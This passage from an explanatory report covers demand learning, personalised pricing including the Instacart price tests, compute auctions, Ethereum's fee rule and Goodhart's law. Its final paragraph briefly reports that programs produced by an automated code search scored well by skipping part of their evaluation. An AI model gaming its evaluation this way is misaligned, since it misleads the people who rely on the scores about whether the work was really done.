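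The smaller gains outside simulators do not prove that simulators overstate gains. SchedMate's simulator was within 3.7% of measurements on a physical cluster, and Glia did better on a four-GPU test system than in simulation, though the two results use different measures. The studies also differ in workload, baseline strength and scale, and a 0.7% gain across Google's fleet can be worth more than a large gain on four GPUs.

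Speeding up one component may also shorten the whole job only slightly. AlphaEvolve made the Gemini kernel 23% faster on average, but this shortened training by only 1%. Shen and colleagues calculate that the kernel accounted for roughly 5% of training time, which limits how much time any improvement to it can save.

A good evaluator can matter more than a good language model. Primus, an agent that configures training across GPUs, uses a performance model to predict the throughput of each candidate. With a crude performance model, Primus found a configuration with a predicted gain of 2.3%, while simply checking 530 configurations found one with a predicted gain of 8.6%. Calibrating the performance model with benchmarks raised the predicted throughput of Primus's choice by 36%. With the calibrated model, Primus did only 10% better than a general coding agent.

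Cheng and colleagues expect program search to work best when only a small piece of code has to change and a reliable test is quick and cheap. If each test takes many hours and costs hundreds of dollars, testing a thousand candidates would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also expect program search to be less useful for problems that a standard optimisation solver can handle directly.

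## Learning prices from sales

Google could test a new ranking rule for Borg by replaying old workloads in a simulator, but a seller can't test a new price by replaying past sales. Those sales show only how many people bought at the price the seller charged, so the seller has to charge the new price to find out how many would buy at it.

### Estimating the demand curve

The demand curve D(p) gives the expected sales at price p. *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing* (2026) defines it for a single customer as the probability that the customer's value, the most they would pay, is at least p. The seller learns little from each visit. If a customer refuses at $5, the seller learns that they value the product below $5, but not how far below.

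Suppose a seller offers a digital download that costs nothing to copy, so revenue equals profit. The seller assumes that demand is linear in price, D(p) = a − bp. Revenue is then p(a − bp), which is highest at p = a/(2b). Each day the seller fits a and b to all sales so far, charges a/(2b), and adds the day's sales to the data.

Suppose the seller sells 7 copies at $3 on the first trial day and 4 copies at $6 on the second. The line through these points is 10 − p, so the seller charges $5, which maximises the estimated revenue p(10 − p). If each copy cost c to supply, the seller would instead maximise (p − c)(a − bp), and the best price would be a/(2b) + c/2. A cost of $2 would raise the best price to $6.

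Price elasticity is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. If demand follows a straight line, a − bp, elasticity at price p is −bp/(a − bp). For the line 10 − p, it is −1 at $5. Revenue peaks where elasticity is −1. If elasticity is −0.4, a 1% price rise loses 0.4% of sales, so the seller should charge more.

This method treats the demand curve as fixed, so it does not account for rivals who adjust their prices or customers who judge a price against earlier ones. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects* (2024) adds the second effect to the model. The method also takes current revenue as the goal, although a seller may care more about keeping customers.

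### Incomplete learning

Two trial days are a small sample. Suppose the true demand curve is 7 − 0.4p. Average sales would then be 5.8 copies at $3 and 4.6 at $6, so selling 7 and 4 is ordinary luck. But the seller now believes in 10 − p and charges $5, where the two curves cross:

| Price | Sales the seller expects | True average sales | True revenue per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5 | 5 | $25.00 |
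| $8.75 | 1.25 | 3.5 | $30.63 |

The seller expects 5 sales a day and gets 5 on average, so each new day seems to confirm the estimate. More data at $5 make the seller surer of demand at that price, but the estimated slope still depends on the two unlucky trial days. Random variation in sales will shift the price, but too little to reveal much about the slope. The seller can therefore go on losing $5.63 a day indefinitely, a failure known as incomplete learning.

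Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2012) studied a seller who knows that demand follows one of two curves but not which. The seller updates the probability of each curve after every sale and charges whatever price currently looks best. In an invented example, the curves are 10 − p and 6.4 − 0.4p, which both predict 4 sales at $6. A seller who gives the first curve a 44% chance finds that $6 maximises expected revenue. Sales at $6 are equally likely under both curves, so the 44% never changes. Harrison and colleagues proved that such a seller can get stuck at this kind of price. They also found that the seller can prevent this with a small change, avoiding prices at which the two curves predict nearly the same sales. Total regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the seller trades.

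Most sellers cannot narrow demand down to two curves. Den Boer and Zwart (2014) allowed a continuous range of curves and showed that a seller who always charges the price that looks best may never find the right one. *A Primal-dual Learning Algorithm for Personalized Dynamic Pricing with an Inventory Constraint* (2018) cites later work by Keskin and Zeevi in which a seller following the same rule sometimes finds the right price, but not always.

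Den Boer and Zwart's remedy forces the price to vary. The seller still charges the price that looks best, unless it falls inside a band around the average of past prices, in which case the seller moves it to the edge of the band. The band narrows as data accumulate, but slowly enough that the seller keeps learning about the slope of the demand curve.

With a wider price band, the seller can detect a wrong slope estimate much sooner. Suppose the invented seller alternates between $4.50 and $5.50, and daily sales vary as they would if customers decided independently. It would take about 220 days for the difference between the believed slope and the true one to reach two standard errors. Alternating between $3.50 and $6.50 would take about 25 days. By the seller's own estimate, however, the wider swings cost $2.25 a day and the narrower ones only $0.25, so a seller who trusts the estimate will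 be reluctant to use the wider band.

### Bandit methods

A seller can also keep a price from getting stuck by treating the choice of price as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The seller picks a handful of possible prices and learns about each from the customers who see it.

Suppose 200 visitors saw a price of $5 and 100 bought, while 20 saw a price of $9 and 5 bought. Average revenue per visitor is $2.50 at $5 and $2.25 at $9. A seller who looked only at these averages would drop the $9 price after showing it to 20 visitors.

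An upper confidence bound, which Google's tuner Vizier also uses, adds a bonus for uncertainty. In one standard version, the score of price p is

p × (q + √(2 ln t / n)),

where q is the share of customers who bought at that price, n the number who saw it, and t the total number of customers so far. Here the scores are $3.66 for $5 and $8.86 for $9, so the next customer sees $9. As n grows, the bonus shrinks, and a poor price soon loses its lead. The bonus of a neglected price rises slowly with t, so the seller eventually tries it again.

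Thompson sampling explores at random instead. For each price, the seller keeps a probability distribution over the true share of customers who would buy. Before each customer arrives, the seller draws one value at random from each distribution, multiplies it by the price, and charges the price with the highest result. If the seller starts with every share equally likely, the distributions after these 220 customers are Beta(101, 101) for $5 and Beta(6, 16) for $9. The $9 distribution is wider, and $9 gives the higher result in about 45% of draws. If $9 is worse, further offers at $9 narrow its distribution around a low value, and the seller charges it less often.

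A seller who treats each price separately doesn't have to assume a shape for the demand curve, but learns nothing about demand at $6 from sales at $5 and needs separate trials for each added price. Both methods also work with a fitted curve. For example, a seller using Thompson sampling can draw a demand line at random from those consistent with the data and charge the price that would be best if that line were correct. While the slope is uncertain, the draws differ, so the price varies without a forbidden band.

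### How fast the loss grows

*The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing* describes regret as the amount a seller would pay to know the demand curve in advance, for instance through market research. Some regret is unavoidable. The main theoretical result is that it generally grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of customers.

A rough calculation explains why. On a straight demand curve, missing the best price by d costs b × d² in revenue. If the seller deliberately moves the price up and down by d, that is the cost of exploring. After t customers, the squared error in the estimated best price is about k/(td²) for some constant k, because wider price changes reveal the slope faster. The loss per customer is therefore about

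b × (d² + k/(td²)).

The loss is smallest when d² = √(k/t), which makes it proportional to 1/√t. Adding up these losses over T customers gives a total regret proportional to √T. When the number of customers grows from 10,000 to a million, total regret grows tenfold, but the average loss per customer falls to a tenth.

The rate depends on what the seller already knows and on how customers behave. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) compares the case where the slope of linear demand is known with the case where it is unknown. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) summarises three cases that Kleinberg and Leighton analysed in 2003.

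| Situation | Growth of regret |
|---|---|
| Every customer has the same unknown value | log log T |
| Linear demand with a known slope | log T |
| Customers' values come from one fixed, unknown distribution | √T, apart from a logarithmic factor |
| Customers' values can change in any way | T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor |

A seller who knows the slope of the demand curve does not need to vary the price to learn demand, because sales at any price reveal the curve's height. The √T rate requires that demand stays fixed and that revenue has a single, rounded peak inside the permitted range of prices. *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (2021) cites a proof by Keskin and Zeevi (2014) that for unknown linear demand, every policy has regret of at least order √T on some demand curves. With Den Boer and Zwart's forced variation, regret grows only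 slightly faster than √T.

These rates apply for large T and omit constants that can determine whether learning is profitable for a product with few buyers. Real demand also drifts, and a seller who gradually stops exploring, as the theory recommends, will notice the drift late.

### Two errors in past sales data

Most sellers would rather learn from their years of sales records than experiment, but the prices in those records were rarely set at random. Suppose a hotel's demand is 14 − p rooms on busy days and 8 − p on quiet days, where p is the price in tens of dollars. The manager knows which days are busy and sets the price that brings in the most revenue on each, selling 7 rooms at $70 on busy days and 4 rooms at $40 on quiet days. A program given only prices and sales will fit a line that predicts one more room sold for every $10 rise in price. It will then recommend raising prices without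 limit, although higher prices reduce sales on both kinds of day.

If the records include everything the manager knew about demand, the program can limit its comparisons to similar days. It can also use price changes that had nothing to do with demand, such as those that followed a rise in the hotel's costs. The most reliable solution is to randomise some prices.

The second error arises because sales records leave out demand that exceeds the stock. If demand is again 10 − p but only 4 units are in stock each day, there are 5 willing buyers and 4 sales at $5, and 3 willing buyers and 3 sales at $7. The line through the recorded sales is 6.5 − 0.5p, which makes $6.50 look like the best price. That price brings in $22.75 a day, but $6 would sell all 4 units for $24. A cloud service has the same problem when it turns requests away at full capacity. The seller can count the rejected requests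 or, failing that, fit a model that treats each sold-out day as a day with demand of *at least* 4. Memory records under Google's Autopilot had a similar gap, because they ended when Borg killed a task.

### Personalised prices: a field experiment

A seller with data on individual customers can estimate a separate demand curve for each kind of customer and charge them different prices. Dubé and Misra (2022) tested this with a real company in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*. The pricing team of ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service that charges employers to advertise jobs, helped run the experiments (Dubé and Misra, 2017, working paper).

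Chicago Booth's *Is a Fair Price the Same Price for All?* describes two experiments. In the first, the researchers randomised prices across customers and used the results to train a demand model. Random prices avoid the hotel's problem, since no manager chose them in response to demand. The model then calculated the best single price and the best price for each customer, given that customer's characteristics. The second experiment tested the model's predictions on new customers.

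The best single price raised profit by 55% over the price the company had been charging. Personalised prices raised it a further 19% above that, for a total gain of 86%. Most of the improvement came from ordinary demand learning, without personalised prices. The 19% is an expected gain calculated from the model, for one company.

Dubé and Misra measured consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Total surplus was slightly lower under personalised prices than under the best single price, yet over 60% of customers were better off. For example, if six customers in ten pay $1 less and the other four pay $3 more, most of them gain, but together the ten pay $6 more. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to those who gain, and Dubé and Misra found that it does under some measures that value equality.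 However, the customers were employers, so the result is only weak evidence about whether poorer households would gain from personalised grocery prices.

### The Instacart price tests

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, bought the pricing-software firm Eversight in 2022. According to Quartz, Instacart began offering retailers tests of individual item prices in 2023 and said it limited them to 10 retail partners. In its marketing material, Instacart claimed that the software could raise a store's sales by 1–3% and noted that shoppers did not know they were in an experiment.

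The tests became widely known through *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), an investigation by the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In September 2025, volunteers opened the same store's Instacart page at the same time, put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts, and took screenshots of the prices. They did this for three Safeway and two Target stores. Of 437 participants, 193 sent in complete and correct records.

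About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gaps reached 23%. One Safeway store in Washington offered a dozen eggs at five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. Shoppers fell into groups that saw identical prices on every item, and one Target had seven such groups. The same basket cost between $114.34 and $123.93 at a Safeway in Seattle, and basket totals varied by about 7% on average.

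Groundwork Collaborative estimated that this could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. The estimate is 7% of Instacart's figure for such a family's annual grocery spending, so it applies to a family that always gets an expensive basket instead of a cheap one. A family that moved between groups at random would lose much less.

The investigators also checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart explained who saw which price. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful. With 193 self-selected volunteers, they could have missed a modest effect, but a randomised test would produce the same pattern of identical price groups with no link to shoppers' traits. This fits the company's first reply, that it assigned customers to groups at random and used no personal or demographic data. Instacart added that food brands may use behavioural data to target discounts.

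Instacart's other claim, that retailers set and control their own prices, was not true of Target. Target told the investigators that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

On 22 December 2025, Instacart ended all item price tests and conceded that they "missed the mark for some customers". It repeated that the tests had never used personal data, and promised that families who buy the same item from the same store at the same time will see the same price. Retailers can still charge different prices in different stores. Instacart still lets retailers and brands test promotions on its customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. The difference between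 a price and a promotion can be slight. In the September tests, every shopper at one store paid $4.99 for a bottle of ketchup, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

### US rules on personal data in prices

No federal law bans personalised prices outright. On 19 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, published a draft policy, the *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*. The FTC concedes that Congress has not given it the power to prohibit the practice in all circumstances. But where customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, it wants sellers to disclose that a price is personalised, what the personalisation is based on, and what types of data it uses. Failing to disclose this would probably count as unfair or deceptive. The public comment period closed on 25 September,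 and in December the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026) still described the statement as a draft.

States and cities have gone further:

- **New York State** has required a notice since November 2025. As Mondaq explains, a business that uses personal data to set a price by algorithm must say so next to the price. The legislature passed a ban in June 2026, but the governor had not yet signed it in late November.
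- **Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey** had enacted bans by August 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Maryland's covers only food. New Jersey's came in July, together with a one-year freeze on new electronic shelf labels, as PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports.
- **Seattle and New York City** acted in the autumn. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that New York's council passed its ban by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation.

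New York City's ban still allows sellers to learn from some customer data. In *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz explains that a shop may base a discount on a customer's purchases from that shop, but may not combine them with browsing history or other personal data. Customers may also ask which data influenced a price and how, and a seller with an opaque model may struggle to answer. Both the ban and the FTC's draft concern prices based on personal data, so they would probably not apply to a purely random test like the one Instacart described.

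Supporters of personalised pricing argue that it helps people who would otherwise go without. Z. John Zhang, a marketing professor, told a Senate hearing in August that sellers could offer lower prices to price-sensitive customers and sell to some who cannot afford a single price set for everyone (Nordqvist, 2026, *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions*). CCIA, a technology industry association, adds that such customers are often poorer. It also argues that sellers cannot know exactly what each person would pay, so many price below their best guess to avoid losing the sale.

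That second argument weakens as the data improve. The FTC reads the limited research as suggesting that customers are less likely to benefit as personalisation becomes more sophisticated. A monopolist who knew the most each customer would pay could charge that amount and take the entire consumer surplus. Competition limits this, but it doesn't always help customers. The FTC cites a 2024 study by Rhodes and Zhou in which customers could be worse off when only some firms personalise than when all or none do.

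Opponents also doubt that disclosure is enough. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, said in a statement quoted by IAPP that shoppers should not have to read a detailed notice for every item to avoid a higher price, and called for bans. A notice helps shoppers only if they can buy elsewhere.

Neither side can say how common the practice is. The FTC's 2025 study of pricing-software firms found that their systems can use location, browsing history and mouse movements. But as Nordqvist points out, the study did not establish which retailers use these capabilities or how many customers have paid more as a result.

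## Using prices to ration shared compute

The sellers in the previous section changed prices to earn more, but an operator with a fixed stock of machines can also use prices to decide who gets them. A scheduler such as Borg allocates machines by priority and quota, so somebody has to judge how much each team's work matters. With prices, users judge this for their own work. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, anyone whose job is worth less than that can wait or run it elsewhere, and the operator doesn't need to know what the job is for. But what users will pay depends on their budgets as well as on how urgent their work is.

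### Finding the price that fills the machines

The operator needs the price at which demand just equals capacity. It can find that price without a model of demand, by charging more when users ask for too much and less when they ask for too little:

next price = price + η × (demand − capacity),

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose demand falls in a straight line, a − bp. The price stops moving at p\* = (a − capacity)/b, where demand equals capacity. At any other price p, excess demand is −b(p − p\*), so

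next price − p\* = (1 − ηb) × (p − p\*).

Each step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηb. The gap shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so ηb must be between 0 and 2. If ηb is below 1, the price approaches p\* from one side. If ηb is between 1 and 2, the price overshoots p\* at each step, but by less each time. If ηb is above 2, the price overshoots by more each time.

In a hypothetical example, an operator has 100 GPUs, and users want 180 − 40p GPUs when the price is p dollars per GPU-hour. Demand equals supply at $2. The price starts at $1.50, so users want 120 GPUs.

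| Step | η = 0.01 (ηb = 0.4) | η = 0.04 (ηb = 1.6) | η = 0.055 (ηb = 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 1 | $1.70 | $2.30 | $2.60 |
| 2 | $1.82 | $1.82 | $1.28 |
| 3 | $1.89 | $2.11 | $2.86 |
| 4 | $1.94 | $1.94 | $0.96 |

With the largest step, demand goes from 120 GPUs to 76, then 129, then 65, and the swings keep growing until the price hits zero. The operator rarely knows b, so it has to guess which steps are safe. A very small step is stable but responds slowly to a surge. If users react late, even a step that passes the stability test can cause oscillation, just as delayed scaling can.

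### Google's internal auction

*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment at Google in which teams of engineers received budgets and bought their compute quotas at auction. Operators had traditionally set these quotas by hand. Processor time, memory and disk in each cluster had separate prices, and teams could also sell quota they already held.

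A bid lists one or more bundles of resources, any of which would do, and the most the team would pay. For example, a team might offer up to $1,000 for 100 processor cores and 400 GB of memory in cluster A, or for the same bundle in cluster B. A program then simulates an auction:

1. Start every resource at a reserve price, the lowest price Google will accept.
2. For each bid, request the cheapest acceptable bundle, or nothing if even that costs more than the team's limit.
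3. Raise the price of every resource for which requests exceed supply.
4. Repeat until no resource is short.

Each round, the price rises by α × excess demand, up to a maximum of δ. Prices never fall during an auction, so they cannot oscillate, but a large increase can overshoot and leave capacity unsold. All winners pay the same price per unit. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the calculation took a few minutes.

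The auction always ends if every participant only buys or only sells. If some teams do both, it may never end, though Stokely and colleagues, who found examples of this, considered them unlikely in practice. The resulting allocation also may not be the best one, because the method stops once it finds prices that fit the bids and the supply.

Google set the reserve price of each resource by multiplying its cost by a weight that rose with utilisation. The weight was above 1 in crowded clusters and at most 1 in underused ones. It rose much more between 80% and 99% utilisation than between 15% and 40%, because Google had no reason to move teams from one underused cluster to another.

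Google ran six auctions over several months. Most bids were for capacity in underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from crowded ones. Some large teams sold their quota in expensive clusters and moved. Others paid a large premium to stay, presumably because moving would have taken more engineering work. A central planner would have had to guess which teams could move more easily.

Teams also learned to use the market. In the last three auctions, the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.09%. Some sellers asked for almost nothing, confident that competition would produce a fair price. Some teams tried to profit by trading between auctions, so Google redesigned its budgeting to discourage hoarding. Stokely and colleagues report significant improvements in utilisation but don't quantify the overall gain, and the experiment had no control group.

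Auctions also impose uncertainty on users. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes two working auctions for research computers, one on the shared network PlanetLab and one on a testbed of sensors. Some users could not accept the risk of losing, so the designers added a fixed "buy-it-now" price at a premium. In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed that researchers proposed compute markets every few years but the idea had not caught on.

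### Amazon's spot prices

Amazon opened bidding to many more people with its spot machines. *Application-centric Resource Provisioning for Amazon EC2 Spot Instances* (2012) describes the early rules. A customer bid a maximum price and kept the machine while the spot price stayed below it. When the spot price rose above the bid, Amazon took the machine back without warning and did not charge for the unfinished hour. Customers who stopped a machine partway through an hour paid for the full hour.

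Customers paid the spot price, not their own bid, so a high bid cost nothing extra unless the price rose. *Birds in the Clouds* (2017) reports that moving most of a computation to spot machines cut its cost from $180 to $70. It also reports that prices were stable enough that a sophisticated bidding strategy seemed unnecessary.

Amazon published its spot prices but not how it set them. In 2013 Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues argued from the price histories that bids usually did not determine the price. They thought it more likely that Amazon drew prices at random from a narrow range, using a hidden reserve price. If they were right, customers could not tell from the price whether the market was stable or demand was rising.

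In late 2017 Amazon stopped using bids to allocate spot machines. It now adjusts spot prices gradually, in line with longer-term supply and demand. Customers can still set a maximum price, but Amazon may reclaim a machine whenever it needs the capacity, so a high maximum no longer protects a job from interruption. Amazon therefore rations spot machines less by price and more by interrupting jobs. The spot-buying policies that OpenEvolve generated respond to those interruptions.

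### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum's rule for pricing computation and its results are both public, so anyone can check them. Ethereum is a blockchain, a record that many computers, called nodes, maintain together. Every node runs every transaction, so Ethereum has to limit the total work to what modest machines can handle. It measures work in units of gas and caps the gas in each block of transactions.

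Users used to bid for space in a block and pay what they bid, which forced them to guess what others would offer. Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019), in *EIP-1559*, proposed a base fee that the software sets automatically, and Ethereum adopted it in August 2021. The target is a half-full block. If a block uses g units of gas and the target is T, then

next base fee = base fee × (1 + ⅛ × (g − T)/T).

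A full block uses 2T and raises the fee by 12.5%, while an empty block lowers it by 12.5%. Six full blocks in a row roughly double the fee, since 1.125⁶ ≈ 2.03. *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2* (2026) points out that the software sending a transaction can calculate the fee in advance, because it depends only on earlier blocks.

Users can add a tip for the block's producer. Ethereum destroys the base fee, because producers would have a reason to push it up if they kept it.

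### Steady fees and unsteady blocks

The rule is a version of the excess-demand update in which the step grows with the price. By the same reasoning as before, the fee settles after small deviations if ⅛ times the price elasticity, ignoring its minus sign, is below 2. This means that a 1% rise in the fee must reduce demand by less than 16%. The condition can fail if many users have similar price limits, because a small rise can then drive most of them away at once.

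*Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) proved that the fee stabilises if it adjusts in small steps, but that larger steps can make it chaotic, never settling into a repeating pattern. Even then the fee stays within limits, but blocks can alternate between full and empty.

Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues observed this in the first month (*Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon*, 2021). During 450 blocks of fairly steady demand, blocks swung between empty and full while the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei (billionths of Ethereum's currency, ether) per unit of gas, so a chart of the fee alone would not have shown the problem.

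The same step was too small for a sudden surge. Shortly before this calm period, average offers jumped from 41 gwei to 1,360 within two blocks. The base fee would need 30 full blocks to rise that much. Until it caught up, users competed through tips, much as they had under the old auction. One block earned its producer 45.6 ether, compared with 2.0 for the block two places earlier.

Reijsbergen and colleagues proposed a variable step that stays small when demand is steady and grows during a surge. In their simulations, it reduced the oscillation and still responded quickly to peaks.

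The rule also makes blocks slightly too large on average. A full block followed by an empty one lowers the fee by 1.6% (1.125 × 0.875 = 0.984). To keep the fee level, about 53% of blocks must be full, which puts the average size about 6% above the target. *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2022) proved that this is the largest possible long-run excess. The actual excess was 2.9% at first and 2.0% after Ethereum changed how it chooses block producers. An exponential rule, which multiplies the fee by 1.125 after a full block and divides it by 1.125 after an empty one, removes this bias.

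### How a block producer can push the fee down

Block producers decide how full their blocks are, so they can influence the fee. Before EIP-1559 launched, *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020) listed a coordinated response by producers among the risks. *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (Azouvi, Goren and colleagues, 2023) showed that a producer with less than half of the network's power could profit from manipulating the fee without coordinating with others.

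Suppose the base fee is 100 and the usual tip is 4. The producer publishes an empty block and gives up the tips, but the base fee falls to 87.5. If the same producer is also chosen for the next block, users can offer a total of 102 instead of 104 and still leave a tip of 14.5. Giving up 4 for a chance at 14.5 pays if that chance is above 27.6%. In general, the attack pays if the producer's share of the network exceeds

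t / (⅛ × b + t′),

where b is the normal base fee, t the normal tip, and t′ the part of that tip which users still pay.

Azouvi and colleagues note that one organisation held more than 30% of the power to produce blocks. However, their model assumes that demand never changes and that users raise their tips as the attacker needs. The model shows an incentive to attack, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done so. Adjusting the price in smaller steps would weaken the incentive, but the price would also respond more slowly to surges in demand.

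### Choosing the step for a purpose

Other blockchains copied the rule and had to adjust it. Polygon's *PIP-6* explains that 20 full blocks raise the fee about tenfold, which takes more than four minutes on Ethereum. Polygon makes a block every two seconds, so its fee rose tenfold in 40 seconds and shut out users who had just made an offer. It proposed making each fee change smaller.

Berger, Felten and Fritsch (2026), in *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559*, analyse a design with two targets, which Robinhood Chain uses. A high target protects nodes from falling behind over a few seconds, and a low one limits how much data they must store over months. Each target has a running total of usage above it. If ℓ and h are the totals for the low and high targets, in millions of units of gas, then with settings close to Robinhood Chain's

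price = minimum price × exp(ℓ/864,000 + h/720).

The low target is 10 million units a second and the high target is 60 million. If usage stays at 11 million, the price rises by about 10% in the first day and reaches 20 times its starting level after 30 days. At 70 million, the price doubles in 50 seconds, and a single step size could not produce both this rate of increase and the slower one.

Berger and colleagues choose the settings by calculating the cheapest way to exceed a long-run limit. With one target, the cheapest plan is to wait for the price to fall to its minimum, use exactly the target amount for as long as possible, then run at full capacity until the end. An operator can pick settings that make even this plan unaffordable. Unlike earlier work on the step size, the method does not need an estimate of how users respond to prices.

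### How AI providers ration inference

AI providers mostly use posted tariffs, price lists that people revise from time to time. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports that most major providers, including Amazon, Anthropic and Google, sell priority in two or three tiers at fixed prices. When traffic is heavy, requests in a more expensive tier go first.

A fixed price cannot respond to a surge, so the queue does the rest of the rationing. If most customers buy the priority tier, they mainly wait behind one another. Providers also have other ways to manage demand:

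- **Batch discounts** attract work that can wait. The provider can run it whenever machines would otherwise be idle.
- **Off-peak rates**, such as those that the Chinese company DeepSeek offered at night for part of 2025, move work to quiet hours. The provider sets the hours in advance, so they don't help with an unexpected surge.
- **Rate limits** cap how much each customer may send in a given time. They protect the service whatever the price, but they treat urgent and trivial requests alike.

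The market for renting whole GPUs also relies heavily on posted prices. The abrupt price changes that SemiAnalysis described respond to utilisation, so they work like the excess-demand update, but in rare, large steps.

### Why serving the highest bidder first can waste compute

An alternative to tiers is to let customers bid and serve the highest bid first. Harris and colleagues show that this can slow a language model down. As in the table-reordering task, the model can reuse earlier work when successive prompts begin with the same text. But the cache that holds this work is small, and serving requests in bid order can place unrelated requests between similar ones, which pushes the old results out before they can be reused.

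Suppose two customers ask about document A and two about document B. Each document has 10,000 tokens, and the cache has room for only one. The bids are $5 and $3 for the requests about A, and $4 and $2 for those about B. If the model answers the highest bids first, it alternates between A and B and must process a document for every request, 40,000 tokens in total. If it answers both requests about A first, it processes each document once, 20,000 tokens in total.

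Harris and colleagues' auction keeps requests with the same opening text together and uses bids only to order the groups. The group with the highest average bid goes first, so here A, with an average of $4, goes before B, with $3. The auction uses the average rather than the highest bid because a large group delays everyone behind it. If ten requests share a document, and one has a bid of $10 while the other nine have bids of zero, their average is $1, so a single request with a bid of $2 should go before them. The same rule applies within a group when some of its requests share more text than others.

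Each customer pays for the loss their bid causes to others. If two unrelated requests bid $5 and $3, the $5 request goes first and pays $3, and the other pays nothing. Under this rule, a customer in a single auction gains nothing by misstating how much speed is worth to them. Google's auction avoided such payments because they are hard to compute for arbitrary bundles and do not give every winner the same unit price.

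In tests on one H100 with a full queue, strict bid order raised the average time to the first token by up to 12 times compared with the auction. The auction was as fast as a scheduler that ignores bids and only groups similar prompts. It gave customers 12–18.6% more total value than that scheduler when values were random, and up to twice as much when similar prompts had similar values. When all the shared text fitted in the cache, strict bid order was no slower, and grouping reduced the total value by about 20%.

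These values were synthetic, and they depended on a request's place in the queue rather than how long it waited. Serving requests strictly in order of bid therefore scored highest on value, even where it made the average wait much longer. Harris and colleagues also leave open how to prevent customers from coordinating their bids.

Customers with a budget would still have to decide how to spread it over many auctions. Harris and colleagues designed a program that bids v/(1 + μ) for a request worth v and updates μ after each auction:

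next μ = μ + η × (amount paid − target spending), but never below 0.

This is the excess-demand update with spending in place of demand and the budget in place of capacity. In a simulation where customers used such programs, total value was about 10% lower than when everyone bid their true value in a single auction. Customers scaled down their bids to different degrees, which could put less valuable requests ahead of more valuable ones.

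## Proxy metrics and the costs they leave out

Every optimiser described so far targets a proxy metric, which the operator usually picks because it has correlated with the goal in the past. That correlation held when nobody was trying to raise the metric, and it can fail once a program searches for ways to do so.

This is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The version most people quote came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that cause this and often occur together.

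### Four ways a metric fails

**Selection on noise**, also called regressional, happens whenever options are chosen by a metric that equals the goal plus a random error. An option with a very high score probably has both a high true value and a lucky error. Choosing the fastest of many measured settings therefore selects partly for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest of the four types to correct, because statistics can estimate how much of a high score is luck.

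**Extreme values** cause trouble when optimisation moves the system outside the range the operator has observed. Sometimes the operator's model is too simple to predict what happens there. For example, with ten replicas on one queue, the invented GPU service answers in 0.10 seconds at 60% utilisation and 0.17 seconds at 90%. A straight line through those points predicts 0.19 seconds at 99%, but the queueing formula gives 1.06 seconds.

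In other cases the system itself behaves differently beyond some point. Suppose a job has a memory limit of 16 GB and its usage peaks at 8 GB. Cutting the limit to 12 GB and then to 9 GB frees memory without affecting the job, so all the evidence so far supports cutting slack further. But if the limit is cut to 7 GB, the scheduler kills the job the next time its usage peaks.

**Causal error** occurs when the operator improves a metric by means that do not advance the goal. Suppose a subscription service charges $10 a month and loses 2% of its customers each month. In its records, high revenue and customer loyalty go together because satisfaction produces both. The service raises the price to $12, which does not increase satisfaction, and the monthly loss of customers rises to 5%. Revenue starts 20% higher and stays above what the old price would have brought in for six months, so the change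 would look successful in a three-month test. But the average customer now stays for 20 months instead of 50, and pays $240 in total instead of $500.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, builders choose a site for a wind farm from measured wind speeds. The turbines then slow the wind, which makes the measurements out of date even if the builders understood the wind perfectly. The simplest causal error is to change the metric directly, as when programs in a code search scored well by skipping part of the evaluation.

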